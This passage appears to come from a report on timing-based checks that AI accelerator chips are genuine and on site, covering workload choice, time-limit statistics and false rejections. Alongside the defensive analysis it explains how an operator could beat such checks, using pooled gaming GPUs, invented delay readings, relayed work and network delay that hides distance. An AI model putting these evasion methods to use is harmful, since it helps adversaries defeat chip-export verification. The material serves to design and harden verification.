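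A chain can again force them to communicate. Suppose each step multiplies a large fixed matrix by a vector, scrambles the result and uses it as the next vector. Each member stores some of the matrix's rows and computes the matching part of the new vector, and then the members exchange their parts. If the matrix is 20,000 by 20,000 with two-byte entries, it takes up 800 megabytes, but the vector takes up only 40 kilobytes. The members therefore exchange so little data that nearly all of the time the exchange takes is latency.

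Let G be the memory bandwidth of the genuine chip, g that of one member, S the number of bytes read per step and E the time for one exchange. The two tie when S/G = S/(ng) + E, which gives

S = E / (1/G − 1/(ng))

Bhimani and colleagues measured 27 microseconds for an 8-kilobyte exchange between their two machines over a fast network protocol, and 143 microseconds over ordinary TCP. If an exchange among four RTX 5090s took 27 microseconds, the four would be faster than an H100 whenever a step read more than about 170 megabytes. At 143 microseconds, the threshold would be about 900 megabytes. If the exchange took only three messages of 0.4 microseconds each, the threshold would be 7.5 megabytes.

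Steps that read so little data create another difficulty, because chips keep recently used data in a cache and can reread it without going to main memory. Alpay and Alpay list a cache of 96 mebibytes for the RTX 5090, so four cards have 384 mebibytes in total. Together they could cache an entire matrix with N = 13,000, while an H100 would have to read most of it from main memory at every step. A bandwidth challenge therefore has to use more data than the whole pool can cache, unless the exchanges alone slow the pool enough.

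Generating text with a language model is a real task of this kind, since the machine rereads the model's weights for every token. When Bhimani and colleagues split models that use all their weights for each token across two machines, the time per token fell to 52 to 58% of the time on one machine, compared with 50% for a perfect split. An 8-billion-parameter model needed 64 exchanges between the machines per token, which took an estimated 1.7 of the 38 milliseconds spent on each token. The experiment shows that pooling memory bandwidth works in practice, though the same exchanges would take up a larger share of the time on RTX 5090s, whose memory is more than six times as fast.

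Memory capacity also adds up across the pool. Three RTX 5090s have 96 gigabytes, more than the H100's 80, and five have 160, more than the H200's 141.

### What a pool costs

A pool costs the adversary more in electricity and space than in chips. The table compares one H100 with the pools of RTX 5090s discussed above, using maximum power ratings.

| Hardware | Use | Power | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
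| One H100 SXM | Genuine chip | 700 W | $1.42 |
| Two RTX 5090s | Independent memory reads | 1,150 W | $0.62 |
| Five RTX 5090s | One large GEMM | 2,875 W | $1.55 |
| Eight RTX 5090s | Transposing chain | 4,600 W | $2.48 |

The H100 figure is Patel and Nishball's estimate of the cost of owning and running one. Luo and colleagues estimate that an RTX 5090 costs $0.31 per hour, with hardware and electricity spread over five years, and that an eight-card server costs about $1,763 per month. The two estimates probably cover different overheads, so small differences between them mean little. Eight RTX 5090s cost about $16,000 at the launch price of $1,999 each.

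The cards also have some value between challenges. Luo and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter language model on up to 96 of them, and calculated that an RTX 5090 offers about 2.7 times as much rated 16-bit computing per dollar as a rented H200. Their comparison favours the RTX 5090 because it sets the cost of owning that card against the price of renting an H200. An adversary who wants H100s for models that need more memory and faster links could still use the pool for smaller models.

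Replacing a whole site with pools would be hard to hide. If every chip at a site of 10,000 H100s faced a transposing chain at the same time, the adversary would need 80,000 RTX 5090s. Those cards would draw 46 megawatts instead of 7 and fill 10,000 eight-card servers instead of 1,250.

Diverting a few chips is much easier. An adversary who removed 100 of the 10,000 H100s would need 800 RTX 5090s in 100 servers. During a test, the site's load would rise by about 390 kilowatts, or less than 6%. On a power meter, that increase might look the same as a change in cooling.

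## Choosing the workload to time

Eight RTX 5090s can finish one large matrix multiplication well ahead of an H100, but they fall behind on a chain of multiplications in which both matrices change at every step. The choice of computation can therefore determine whether a timing margin exists.

### Requirements that conflict

A good workload has five properties:

- It loads a resource in which the genuine chip is well ahead of plausible impostors.
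- A pool cannot split it without exchanging a lot of data.
- Genuine chips all take nearly the same time to finish it.
- The verifier's code already runs near the chip's peak, so an adversary cannot find much faster code.
- The verifier can check the answer cheaply.

The first and third often conflict. The H100 has 4.7 times the RTX 5090's rated 16-bit arithmetic speed but only 1.9 times its memory bandwidth. Yet genuine chips vary far less in memory speed than in arithmetic speed. *ClusterBench* reports months of repeated tests at a German university computing centre. Across 304 A100s, speeds varied by less than 5% in double-precision GEMM and by less than 0.05% in a program that streams data from memory. The A40, H100 and H200 were just as consistent in the streaming program.

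Those figures cover the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles, and each run lasted at least ten minutes, which averages out short delays. Memory tests can also produce outliers. In *Concurrency Response of Plain Global Loads on the NVIDIA H100*, Manjunath and Ramachandra (2026) ran the same memory test ten times on one H100. Eight runs agreed to within 0.6%, one was up to 8% slow, and one ran at about half speed. The clock was normal in both slow runs, and the researchers could not explain the slowdowns.

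Memory reads leave little room for faster code. On three H100s, Manjunath and Ramachandra reached 91 to 94% of the rated bandwidth, so better code could read at most 10% faster. But the verifier's own code has to be well tuned, because bandwidth fell by 35% when each thread requested eight pieces of data at a time instead of two. A time limit based on that slower version would be about 50% too long.

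Matrix multiplication leaves more room for improvement, since the H100's 720 trillion operations per second is only 73% of its rating. Kernels written by AI systems now close some of that gap. *CUDA-L2* (2025) describes multiplication kernels that a language model wrote with the help of reinforcement learning. They were on average 11.4% faster than Nvidia's cuBLASLt library with automatic tuning, across 1,000 matrix configurations on the A100. More complicated tasks can leave even more room for improvement. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports that a generated kernel for one type of language-model layer ran 1.71 times as fast as the baseline in a 2026 contest.

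A plain multiplication is therefore a safer workload than a realistic piece of a language model, and the verifier should tune it with the same AI tools before setting a time limit. SAGE, which checks GPU software by timing a checksum, also works only if no faster code exists.

Random-projection checks can verify a single matrix product with little computation, because each repetition at least halves the chance that a wrong product passes, and twenty repetitions leave at most about one chance in a million. A long chain is harder to check this way, since the verifier would need every intermediate matrix. In ten seconds, an H100 completes about 52,000 multiplications of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, and the results would fill 1.8 terabytes. Running the same chain on a trusted chip of the same model and comparing hashes is simpler. Preparing a different ten-second challenge for each of 10,000 chips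 would take one trusted chip 28 hours.

### Four tests on a T4 and an H100

Monfared and colleagues measured four candidate workloads on Nvidia's T4 and H100 chips. They also ran each test alongside language models on the same chip.

The hash search was a puzzle like those that Bitcoin miners solve, but it used Argon2, a hash function designed to need a lot of memory. Each thread had one megabyte. The T4 found 1,000 solutions, and longer solve times were exponentially rarer. A language model occupying 2 gigabytes of the chip's memory delayed the solutions moderately, and one occupying 9 gigabytes delayed them more.

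The T4 took almost the same time to run the 256 parallel squaring chains in all 100 trials of each chain length, and the time grew nearly in proportion to the length. Squaring uses the general-purpose units, so language models slowed the chains to the extent that they also used those units.

The GEMM puzzle, a search for a matrix product that meets a set condition, ran on the H100's matrix units with 32,768 by 32,768 matrices. At 720 trillion operations per second, each attempt would take about a tenth of a second. The solve times again followed an exponential distribution. Larger language models caused longer delays because they share the matrix units with the puzzle.

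The last test checks that data sits in the chip's own memory. The verifier has the H100 store 60 gigabytes of random data, then at an unpredictable moment asks for a hash that draws on it. The H100 returned the hash more than 350 milliseconds sooner when the data was in its own memory than when it had to fetch the data from the server's memory. The two cases were easy to tell apart across 550 measurements. A language model with 72 billion parameters did not fit alongside the data, so some of the data moved to the server's memory and the hash came back late.

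In a ten-minute comparison with a language model running throughout, the hash search, the chains and the GEMM puzzle ran continuously and noticeably raised the chip's power draw. The memory test ran about once a minute and added almost no power draw, but it occupied 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory throughout. Power matters much less for an occasional challenge, because a one-minute warm-up and a ten-second test use about 14 watt-hours on a 700-watt chip.

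The slowdowns from language models help detect hidden activity, but they would cause false rejections for a verifier who only wants to know whether the chip is present. This is another reason to stop all other jobs first.

Monfared and colleagues did not time many chips of either model, so their distributions show variation between runs but not between chips. They also did not test whether a different chip could answer in time. The closest they came was moving the data to the server's memory, but the same H100 still did the computing. They set no formal thresholds for these tests and did not measure false rejection or false acceptance rates.

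### Why random searches need many samples

Suppose a chip makes R tries per second and each succeeds with probability p. The chance that it still has no solution after t seconds is

e^(−Rpt)

The mean and standard deviation of the solve time are both 1/(Rp). Failed attempts don't make later ones more likely to succeed, so a chip that has been searching for a minute has the same expected time left as one that has just started.

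The time taken to find a single solution is therefore a poor measure of a chip's speed. To keep false rejections to one in a thousand, the time limit would have to be 6.9 times the genuine chip's mean solve time. An impostor half as fast would meet that limit 97% of the time.

Adding up the times of n solutions reduces the relative standard deviation to 1/√n. If the verifier may wrongly reject a genuine chip once in a thousand tests and wrongly accept an impostor equally often, it needs about 80 solutions to exclude an impostor that takes twice as long on average, and about 560 for one that takes 30% longer. These figures assume that luck is the only source of variation, so differences between genuine chips would raise them.

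Monfared and colleagues recommend at least 20 solutions and a false-rejection rate between 1% and 10%. With 20 solutions and a 1% rate, the half-speed impostor would still pass 18% of the time. Their basic protocol is stricter on genuine chips because it compares the average time with the expected time at the minimum acceptable speed. A chip running at exactly that speed would fail nearly half the time. A statistical version in the paper's appendix corrects this.

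Fixed-length work avoids the problem because a set number of multiplications requires the same number of operations on every run, so only the hardware and its conditions affect the measured time. For the GEMM puzzle, this means timing a fixed sequence of products instead of a search.

### Comparing the candidates

The table rates each workload assuming the genuine chip is an H100. Monfared and colleagues did not test two of the workloads, the GEMM chain and the plain read from memory.

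| Workload | Spread on genuine chips | Resistance to single impostors | Resistance to pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash search | Standard deviation equals the mean for one solution | Moderate if the hash needs much memory, otherwise weak | None |
| Parallel sequential chains | Narrow on a T4, no fleet data | Weak | Almost none |
| One large GEMM | From under 5% to 14% | Strong against the RTX 5090, A100 and H20 | Almost none |
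| GEMM chain, both matrices changing | Probably similar to one GEMM | Strong against the same chips | Strong for RTX 5090s, weak for linked A100s |
| Streaming from memory | Under 0.05% in one centre, up to 38% among rented chips | Moderate, but none against the H20 | Weak |
| Data held in the chip's memory | No fleet data | Excludes chips with too little memory | Weak |

Monfared and colleagues rate the hash search as harder to outsource than GEMM. That may be right for a single custom circuit, because Argon2's memory requirement limits how much it can gain. But the rating is misleading for a pool, because its members can search separately.

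Parallel chains give a poor timing margin against gaming cards because the chains use only the general-purpose units. Alpay and Alpay list 170 streaming multiprocessors for the RTX 5090, against the H100's 132. The RTX 5090 also has a faster clock, so it would be 1.6 times as fast as the H100 if each multiprocessor did the same work per clock cycle.

The memory test excludes a single RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes. But three of them could hold the 60 gigabytes, and they would need to exchange little data if each part of the hash used only one card's share. To force an exchange, each read would have to determine the address of the next, which could be anywhere in the 60 gigabytes.

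### Testing several resources at once

An impostor can match a genuine chip in one resource and lag in another. If each resource has its own time limit, the impostor has to meet every limit. The table shows the impostor's time divided by an H200's for each test, based on rated speeds. In the combined tests, the H200 spends half its time on arithmetic and half on reading memory.

| | H100 as impostor | H20 as impostor | Lower of the two |
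|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 1.00 | 6.7 | 1.00 |
| Memory bandwidth only | 1.43 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Both, one limit on the total | 1.22 | 3.9 | 1.22 |
| Both, separate limits | 1.43 | 6.7 | 1.43 |

With separate limits, each impostor has to pass the test it is worst at. A single limit on the total is less effective because the H100 loses no time on the arithmetic, which halves its overall delay.

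Each separate limit gives a genuine chip another chance to fail. The increase in failures may be small if the same slow chips fail both tests.

An adversary could also use different hardware for each part, such as an H100 for the arithmetic and three RTX 5090s for the memory reads. To make this slow, the verifier can alternate between the two parts and have the memory part read what the arithmetic part has just written. About 1,200 products of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices fill 40 gigabytes and take an H200 roughly 0.23 seconds to compute. Sending them to another chip at 56 gigabytes per second, the speed of the fastest link between RTX 5090s, takes 0.7 seconds. But an adversary with NVLink could send them fast enough.

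### Memory delays as a sign of the chip model

A faster chip can finish early and wait, so no limit on total time can expose it, but the pattern of delays inside the chip might. In a large GPU, some streaming multiprocessors are physically closer to a given part of the memory than others, so their reads from it return sooner.

Alpay and Alpay mapped these differences on five rented GPUs, each a different model. Their program runs on one multiprocessor at a time and times reads from 64 addresses spread across the memory. It then checks whether the multiprocessors divide into two groups with different patterns of delay.

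Of the three models tested this way, the V100 showed no division. The H200's 132 multiprocessors split into two groups of 66, and reading from the far side took 31 clock ticks longer. The B200's 148 split into two groups of 74, matching its two-die construction, with a difference of 30 ticks. Such differences are easy to measure, because delays on a fully loaded RTX 5090 typically shifted by only 0.09 ticks over six hours.

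Measuring one specimen of each model cannot show how much the pattern varies within a model. The H200 and B200 patterns are also quite similar, and a B200 that used only 66 multiprocessors on each die might look much like an H200. The H100 is from the same generation as the H200 and probably has the same division, so this test may not distinguish them either.

Later measurements suggest that the result depends on how the program reads memory. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing CUDA Locality Domains on Blackwell GPUs*, tested eight B300s, which also have two dies. Reading from memory attached to the other die took 191 to 193 nanoseconds longer on all eight. When the data was already in the cache, the difference was about 3 nanoseconds.

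The difference on the B200 was 15.5 nanoseconds, far below the B300's figure for main memory. The B200's shorter delay was 278 ticks, or about 141 nanoseconds. That is close to the 136 nanoseconds Wang and colleagues measured for cached data and well below the 295 they measured for main memory. Alpay and Alpay may therefore have timed the cache, although they intended their reads to bypass it. *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* (2026) describes a safer method, in which the program discards the cached copy before each read. Testing several chips of each model with that method could make the pattern a much clearer sign of a two-die chip.

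Delay maps also contain finer detail that differs between chips of the same model. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, told two L40s apart every time, although the chips' average delays were almost identical. Some of the detail shifted under load. A classifier trained on one idle L40 could identify individual multiprocessors, but it was right only 8.5% of the time when the chip was busy. A test for the chip model should therefore rely on coarse features, such as the number and size of the groups.

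### Invented readings

An untrusted host could report delays that nobody measured. The program times each read with the GPU's own clock counter, and the results reach the verifier through the operator's server. Alpay and Alpay condense the measurements into a certificate with hashes, which shows whether anyone has changed the file since, but not whether the reads took place. An operator who had once mapped a genuine H200 could send that map from a B200, with a little noise added.

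Alpay and Alpay argue that the map prevents relaying, because a substitute chip would not reproduce it. This holds only if the substitute runs the program as written. Their method is better suited to a cloud customer who controls the software than to a regulator who suspects the operator. Signing the readings with a key stored in the chip would help only if nobody had copied the key.

Rounding errors also indicate the chip model. Monfared and colleagues propose running a calculation whose errors depend on the GPU model, then using the result as a key in the memory test. But the calculation and its input never change, so an adversary could obtain the key once from a genuine chip and copy it to every impostor. Using a new random input each time would prevent this.

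The verifier could instead time memory delays from outside, using a long chain of reads in which each read determines the address of the next. A newer chip is not necessarily faster at this. Each read took about 353 nanoseconds on the H100s that Manjunath and Ramachandra tested and 466 nanoseconds on a B300 with its default memory layout. A chain that took the H100 10 seconds would take that B300 13.2 seconds, and the B300 could not hide the difference by waiting, because that would only make it slower.

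But the adversary can keep the data and the computation on the same die, because half of a B300's memory is about 135 gigabytes, enough to hold everything that fits on an H100. Wang and colleagues measured 295 nanoseconds per read with this layout, so the B300 would finish in 8.4 seconds.

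## Setting the time limit and counting false rejections

Once the verifier has fixed the workload and the test conditions, setting the time limit takes four steps:

1. Run the challenge on a large random sample of genuine chips, exactly as the real tests will run.
2. Decide what share of genuine tests may fail.
3. Sort the measured times and read the limit off the slow end.
4. Compare the limit with the estimated time of the fastest impostor. If the impostor would finish within it, look for a better workload or set a separate limit for each chip.

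The tolerable failure rate depends mainly on how many failures the verifier can follow up. If it tests 100,000 chips a month and has the staff to look into 100 failures, it can tolerate one false rejection in a thousand.

Suppose the verifier times 10,000 chips once each. If it sets the limit at the 11th-slowest time, the ten slower chips fail, which is 0.1% of the sample. Another sample would give a slightly different limit, and the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Setting the limit at the fifth-slowest time instead gives more than 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 0.1%. Repeated runs on a few chips can't replace a large sample, because a thousand runs on ten chips show how much each of the ten varies but almost nothing about the slowest chip in a thousand.

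When the margin is wide, the limit can be set somewhat above the usual genuine times. If nearly all genuine chips finish within 10.6 seconds and the fastest impostor needs 16, a limit of 12 seconds avoids most false rejections. The impostor would have to take 25% less time than estimated to pass.

The sample will contain some faulty chips, and nobody can say beforehand which ones. Microsoft has the same problem with the servers in its Azure cloud. *SuperBench* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes software that finds the server with the most typical results and excludes every server whose results differ too much from it. The software then finds the most typical of the remaining servers and repeats this until the set of excluded servers stops changing. Over two years it flagged 10.36% of servers as defective, though it tests networks and disks as well as GPUs.

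A cloud company can send those servers for repair. A verifier should likewise leave a slow chip out of the sample only if the operator has agreed to repair or replace it.

### Why a bell curve misleads

Run times rarely follow a bell curve, so a time limit calculated from the mean and standard deviation of a few dozen runs can be unreliable. A limit 3.09 standard deviations above the mean would reject about one genuine run in a thousand if the times followed a bell curve, but it can reject more or fewer if they don't. *MPI Benchmarking Revisited* (2015) found that the times of common operations on parallel computers did not follow a bell curve, and advises researchers to check the shape of the distribution before calculating anything from it.

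Chen and Revels (2016), in *Robust benchmarking in noisy environments*, explain why running times have a sharp lower edge and a long upper tail. A program needs a minimum time for its own instructions, and interruptions by the operating system or other programs can only add to it. Averaging did not restore the bell curve in their tests. Even means of 10,000 measurements were skewed for some programs, fell into two clusters for others, or drifted upwards. GPUs are a partial exception to the sharp lower edge, because a cool chip can briefly run faster than usual.

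An invented fleet shows how large the error can be. In 99% of tests, the chips average 10.0 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.2. The other 1% of tests come from slow chips that average 11.5 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.3. The whole fleet has a mean of 10.02 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.25, so the bell-curve formula gives a one-in-a-thousand limit of 10.8 seconds. Nearly all tests of the slow chips exceed that limit, so the real failure rate is 1%, ten times the target. To fail only one test in a thousand, the limit would have to be 11.9 seconds.

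Chebyshev's inequality can set a time limit from the mean and standard deviation alone, whatever the shape of the distribution, but the limit is very loose. It guarantees at most one failure in a thousand only at 31.6 standard deviations from the mean, which for this fleet would be 17.9 seconds. Measuring the tail directly is nearly always better.

The choice of rule matters less when the two groups are far apart. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (Doku and Dinda, 2025) looks for malware on a small ARM computer board by timing a program that repeatedly scans the board's fast memory. The scan took about 9.59 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.185 milliseconds. Tampering added roughly 1 or 4 milliseconds, which is 5 or 22 standard deviations.

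They tried three rules for setting the limit, based on percentiles, the mean and standard deviation, and the median. None missed any tampering. They reported no false alarms for the first two rules, and a 9% rate for the third in one of two comparisons. The zeros are weak evidence that false alarms are rare. The percentile rule flags the most extreme 5% of genuine runs by design, so it should produce about 5% false alarms on new runs. With only 50 genuine runs, even a true rate of 5.8% would produce no false alarms one time in twenty.

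### SAGE, a worked precedent

The closest precedent on an AI accelerator is *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022; final version 2023), a system designed to check whether a GPU is running exactly the code it received, even if malicious software controls the server.

SAGE sends the GPU an unpredictable challenge and a program that computes a checksum over its own code. If an attacker alters the program, the checksum comes out wrong. The attacker can add instructions that correct the checksum, but these take time. The program keeps the GPU's arithmetic units as busy as possible, so that no idle capacity is left to hide the extra work.

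The main test ran a loop of 428 instructions 100,000 times on an Nvidia A100 and reached 99% of the chip's peak speed. Over 100 runs, the mean run time was 0.4941 seconds and the standard deviation was 0.0009. Ivanov and colleagues set the limit 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, at 0.4964 seconds. They then added one instruction that did nothing, the smallest change an attacker could make. The mean rose to 0.4977 seconds, and the fastest altered run took 0.4966 seconds, just over the limit.

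They estimate a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%, assuming that the times follow a bell curve, but a bell curve would give 0.6% at that distance from the mean. They restart the check after a failure. One hundred runs are too few to test either figure, because the expected number of false alarms is less than one. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.5% would take about 600 runs with none late.

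If the altered runs' times had followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation as the unaltered program's, about 7% of them would have beaten the limit, but none did. The times may have varied less, or they may have had the sharp lower edge that Chen and Revels describe. The fastest altered run missed the limit by only 0.2 milliseconds, so the margin was 1.0004.

Such a thin margin works only because SAGE compares a chip with itself. The verifier has the chip's exact model and clock speed and runs on the same server. On a different A100 that was 1% slower, the unaltered program would average 0.499 seconds and miss the limit in more than 99% of runs. A limit long enough for a fleet whose speeds vary by several per cent would let some altered programs pass. The added instruction lengthened the run by 0.7%, so if the limit were 5% above the mean, an attacker on a typical chip could add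 about six instructions and usually still finish in time.

### Per-chip baselines

Given SAGE's precision, each chip could have its own time limit. The verifier would time each chip at registration and later allow that time plus a small percentage for variation between runs. Differences between chips would then no longer use up the margin.

Per-chip limits help less than they seem to, because an adversary can choose which chips to take. Suppose an impostor takes 8% longer than a typical genuine chip. Under a single limit 10% above the typical time, it could replace any chip in the fleet. If each chip's limit is 2% above its own baseline, the impostor can replace only chips that are at least 5.9% slower than typical. That might be only 100 chips out of 10,000, but the adversary would take those 100. Per-chip baselines therefore need a ceiling, and any chip above it should go back for repair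 instead of receiving a generous limit.

Whether each device needs its own baseline depends on the hardware. In *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation*, Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues tested this on 31 identical office PCs at the US research organisation MITRE. When the PCs' processors ran a self-checking program, time limits taken from one PC worked on the others. The researchers then timed the same program with the PCs' TPMs, small security chips that count time in their own ticks. Although the TPMs were the same model, their tick counts differed between PCs, so each PC needed its own baseline. AI accelerators, which set their own clock speeds, behave more like the TPMs.

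**Registration** takes little computing time. A one-minute warm-up and ten runs of ten seconds take 160 seconds per chip, or about 4,400 chip-hours for 100,000 chips. At $1.42 per chip-hour, this costs roughly $6,300. Ten runs give a good estimate of a chip's typical speed, but estimating the slow tail of its run times would take thousands. The verifier can divide every run time by that chip's own median and pool the million resulting ratios to find one allowance for all chips.

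This works only if all chips are about equally consistent. At MITRE, one PC's times had a standard deviation of 436 microseconds, while no other PC's exceeded 139. A chip whose times varied that much more than the others' would need a wider allowance or a repair.

Where chips are registered matters more than the cost of registering them. Tee and Happel would register chips before sale, which prevents an operator from slowing a chip down to get a longer time limit. But the factory's cooling differs from the buyer's, so a verifier could measure each chip once at the factory and again on site, and question any chip that has slowed more than its neighbours.

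**Ageing** can make a baseline out of date. The A100's memory has spare rows that replace failing ones. Xiong and colleagues found that 83.3% of servers with more than ten such repairs ran real workloads more slowly, against 5.6% of those with one to ten. Only 0.18% of servers were so heavily repaired, which would be about 22 of the 12,500 eight-GPU servers needed to hold 100,000 chips. At MITRE, one PC's TPM timings became much more erratic than in earlier experiments, and Kovah and colleagues could only suggest that they had worn it out.

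**Changes to software or cooling** also require new baselines. Doku and Dinda recommend repeating the calibration whenever a device's power, cooling or firmware changes, and Azure retunes its tests after driver updates. But every new baseline is a chance to register an impostor. For software updates, Kovah and colleagues propose running the old version first and accepting a baseline for the new version only if the old one finishes on time.

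That method does not work when a chip moves to another building, because the chip's old speed may no longer apply. A fingerprint could confirm that the same chip arrived. Alpay and Alpay found that their maps of memory delays stayed almost identical (a correlation of at least 0.9998) while the memory load changed. However, they compared snapshots within single runs, on two chips of different models, and did not move either chip. Until someone has tested fingerprints after transport, an inspector would have to confirm the move.

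Given these drawbacks, per-chip baselines make sense mainly where a single limit leaves little or no margin. If the fastest impostor takes twice as long as the slowest acceptable genuine chip, one limit for the whole fleet is simpler and gives the operator less to dispute.

### False rejections in a large fleet

A low failure rate still produces many failures when the fleet is large. If a verifier tests 100,000 genuine chips every day and 0.5% fail by chance, 500 chips fail each day. Testing each chip once a month instead would reduce this to 500 failures a month.

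Retests remove most of these failures. If a chip's tries are independent, the chance of failing two in a row is 0.5% of 0.5%, which leaves 2.5 rejections a day. But if the fleet also contains 100 chips that are permanently slower than the limit, those chips fail every test. About 102 chips then fail both tries each day, nearly all of them the same chips as the day before. The slow chips need a repair or their own time limit.

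Even random failures are independent only if the cause of the first has passed before the retest. A cooling fault that lasts an hour will make a chip fail again two minutes later, but a retest the next day is less likely to be affected by the same fault.

Retests also help impostors. The table assumes a genuine chip fails 0.5% of its tries, an impostor passes 10% of its tries, and all tries are independent. It leaves out the permanently slow chips.

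| Rule | Genuine chips rejected per day | Chance that the impostor passes |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 500 | 10% |
| Pass at least one of two | 2.5 | 19% |
| Pass at least one of three | 0.01 | 27% |
| Pass at least two of three | 7.5 | 2.8% |

Requiring two passes out of three makes both kinds of error less likely than a single test does. But every chip then needs at least two tests, whereas retesting only the failures adds 500 tests to the original 100,000. A verifier could retest only the failures on routine days and require two passes out of three when it has some reason for suspicion.

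An impostor also has to keep passing, and one with a 19% chance each day has less than one chance in 100,000 of getting through a week of daily tests. That holds only if each pass is a matter of luck, because an impostor that is reliably faster than the limit will pass however many tests the verifier runs.

Kovah and colleagues used a similar rule at MITRE. They measured each PC about 200 times, set limits three standard deviations on either side of the mean, and raised an alarm only after several results in a row fell outside those limits. If the results were normally distributed, 0.27% would fall outside. In the comparisons printed in their paper, which test PCs against their own limits and one another's, 1.3% did, nearly five times as many. But no PC produced more than two such results in a row, so requiring three before raising an alarm would have prevented any false alarms in these data.

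### Sequential tests

Scoring each answer only as pass or fail discards information, because a slightly late answer counts the same as a very late one. A sequential test uses the times themselves and continues until the evidence is strong enough. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard version in the 1940s.

Take a chip with a baseline of 10.0 seconds and an impostor that needs 10.2, both with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds between runs. After each run, the verifier adds a score to a running total:

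score = 20 × (time − 10.1)

The score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the impostor is to produce that time than the genuine chip is. The factor of 20 is the difference between the two means divided by the square of the standard deviation, and 10.1 is the midpoint between the means. A typical genuine run scores −2 and a typical impostor run +2. The verifier accepts the chip when the total falls to −6.9 and rejects it when the total rises to +6.9. The limit of 6.9 is the logarithm of 999, which keeps both error rates at or below about one in a thousand.

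On average, this takes about four runs. A test with a fixed number of runs would need ten for the same error rates. A single run would have much higher error rates, because any time limit that excluded this impostor would also reject many genuine chips. Four ten-second runs take less than a minute back to back. Spreading them over several days delays the result further but makes it less likely that a temporary fault affects them all.

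Long tails matter here too, because a single genuine run that an interruption stretches to 12 seconds scores 38, which is enough to cause a rejection. Capping each score at 2 or 3 prevents this but requires a few more runs. The formula also assumes that the verifier knows the genuine chip's average. If the verifier uses a fleet-wide baseline instead, a genuine chip that is permanently 2% slow looks exactly like the impostor, and more runs would only make the verifier more confident in rejecting it.

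When a result is unclear, Doku and Dinda let the verifier either repeat the challenge or lengthen it. Repeating is usually better for GPUs, because the same fault may last through an entire long run.

The verifier has to compute the correct answer to every repeat, which is slow on an ordinary processor. In SAGE's main test, checking a half-second GPU run took 21.6 seconds on one server processor and 102 seconds on another.

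### After a failed test

Most failures will have an innocent cause, so the first responses should be quick and cheap, and physical inspection should come last:

1. **Look for a shared cause.** If many chips at one site were late at the same moment, the network, the cooling or the power supply is the likely reason.
2. **Retest.** The verifier sends a new seed after a full warm-up. If the chip fails again, it gets a further test at an unannounced time within the next few days.
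3. **Health check.** The operator looks for faults, repairs what it finds and asks for another test by a set deadline.
4. **Inspection.** Someone visits the site, finds the chip and times it in a server that is known to work normally.

The number of failures at a site is informative before anyone investigates a chip. At a site with 10,000 genuine chips and a 0.5% failure rate, about 50 should fail a first test, and the count should usually stay between 36 and 64. A heatwave could cause a jump to 150, far outside that range, but so could 100 impostors that are slightly too slow.

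The health check must include the challenge's own computation, because a chip can pass standard diagnostics and still answer the challenge late. Xiong and colleagues report that 4.7% of the servers in one set of Microsoft clusters slowed down on real workloads over three months. Of those servers, 21.5% were slow on only one of the six common workloads that engineers tried.

A deadline of a day or two would be too short. In Azure, 38.1% of incidents took more than a day to resolve and 10.3% took more than two weeks. The operator could instead take the chip out of service and register a replacement, much as Azure replaces failed servers with healthy ones from a reserve. But an operator could also claim that a chip is out for repair when it has left the country, so the verifier would want confirmation from whoever received the chip and would want to test it when it returns.

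Inspectors could not visit 500 chips a day, or even 2.5 a day, which is about 900 a year. A third independent try cuts chance rejections to four or five a year. The remaining rejections would come mainly from persistent problems, such as broken chips, badly cooled slots and impostors, which an inspector can tell apart.

### Network delay

The verifier's measurement also includes the time the seed and the answer take to cross the network. Kovah and colleagues tested the effect of this delay on MITRE's office network, where their server checked the 31 PCs across ten network links, through six switches and three routers. Each check took about 111 milliseconds. A tampered program took on average only 1.7% longer, or about 2 milliseconds, but the tampering was still clearly visible.

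The PCs also counted their own processor cycles during the checks, so the researchers could separate computing time from network travel time. Most of the unusually slow or fast results came from the PCs, not the network. In another test, the researchers moved two PCs to five places between one and ten links from the server. The first router made very little difference, but the times rose once messages crossed three. They therefore took the upper limit from the farthest place.

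They were less hopeful about wide-area networks, where delays vary more. They judged that a software-only test would have to run for a prohibitively long time before the timing difference stood out from that variation. But they wanted checks of about 100 milliseconds, because each one froze the PC and its user would notice anything longer. A data centre can pause a GPU for ten seconds, so a 1.7% difference becomes 170 milliseconds, more than delays on a good long-distance connection normally vary. Monfared and colleagues likewise found that the gap of more than 350 milliseconds in their memory test remained clearly detectable when they ran it remotely.

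A fixed allowance for network delay is safer than sending a ping just before the challenge and subtracting its delay. An operator who controls the line could hold back the ping and then send the challenge's answer at full speed, which would give an impostor extra computing time. If the verifier allows 100 milliseconds for the network in a ten-second challenge, an impostor gains at most 1%.

Putting the clock near the chip would remove most of the delay. SAGE's verifier sits in the same server as the GPU, about half a microsecond away. Doku and Dinda recorded times to the microsecond with a cheap microcontroller next to the board. A regulator could do the same with a sealed timer inside a data centre, but someone would have to install it and make sure nobody tampered with it.

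### Why distance needs a separate timing

An on-time answer is weak evidence of where the computation took place. At MITRE, a slow laptop took 128 milliseconds to complete the check itself. When it passed the work to a faster PC on the same network segment, the answer came back in 111 milliseconds, because the faster computation saved more time than the network added.

A longer computation leaves more room to hide a delay. Tee and Happel's fingerprint program takes about 2.9 seconds on an H200, and their proposal also uses its response time to judge distance. They warn that an adversary could hide a longer journey in the program's normal variation. If that variation were 1 per cent, it would hide 29 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so allowing for the round trip, the chip could be about 2,900 kilometres farther away. At the full speed of light,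 the distance would be 4,350 kilometres.

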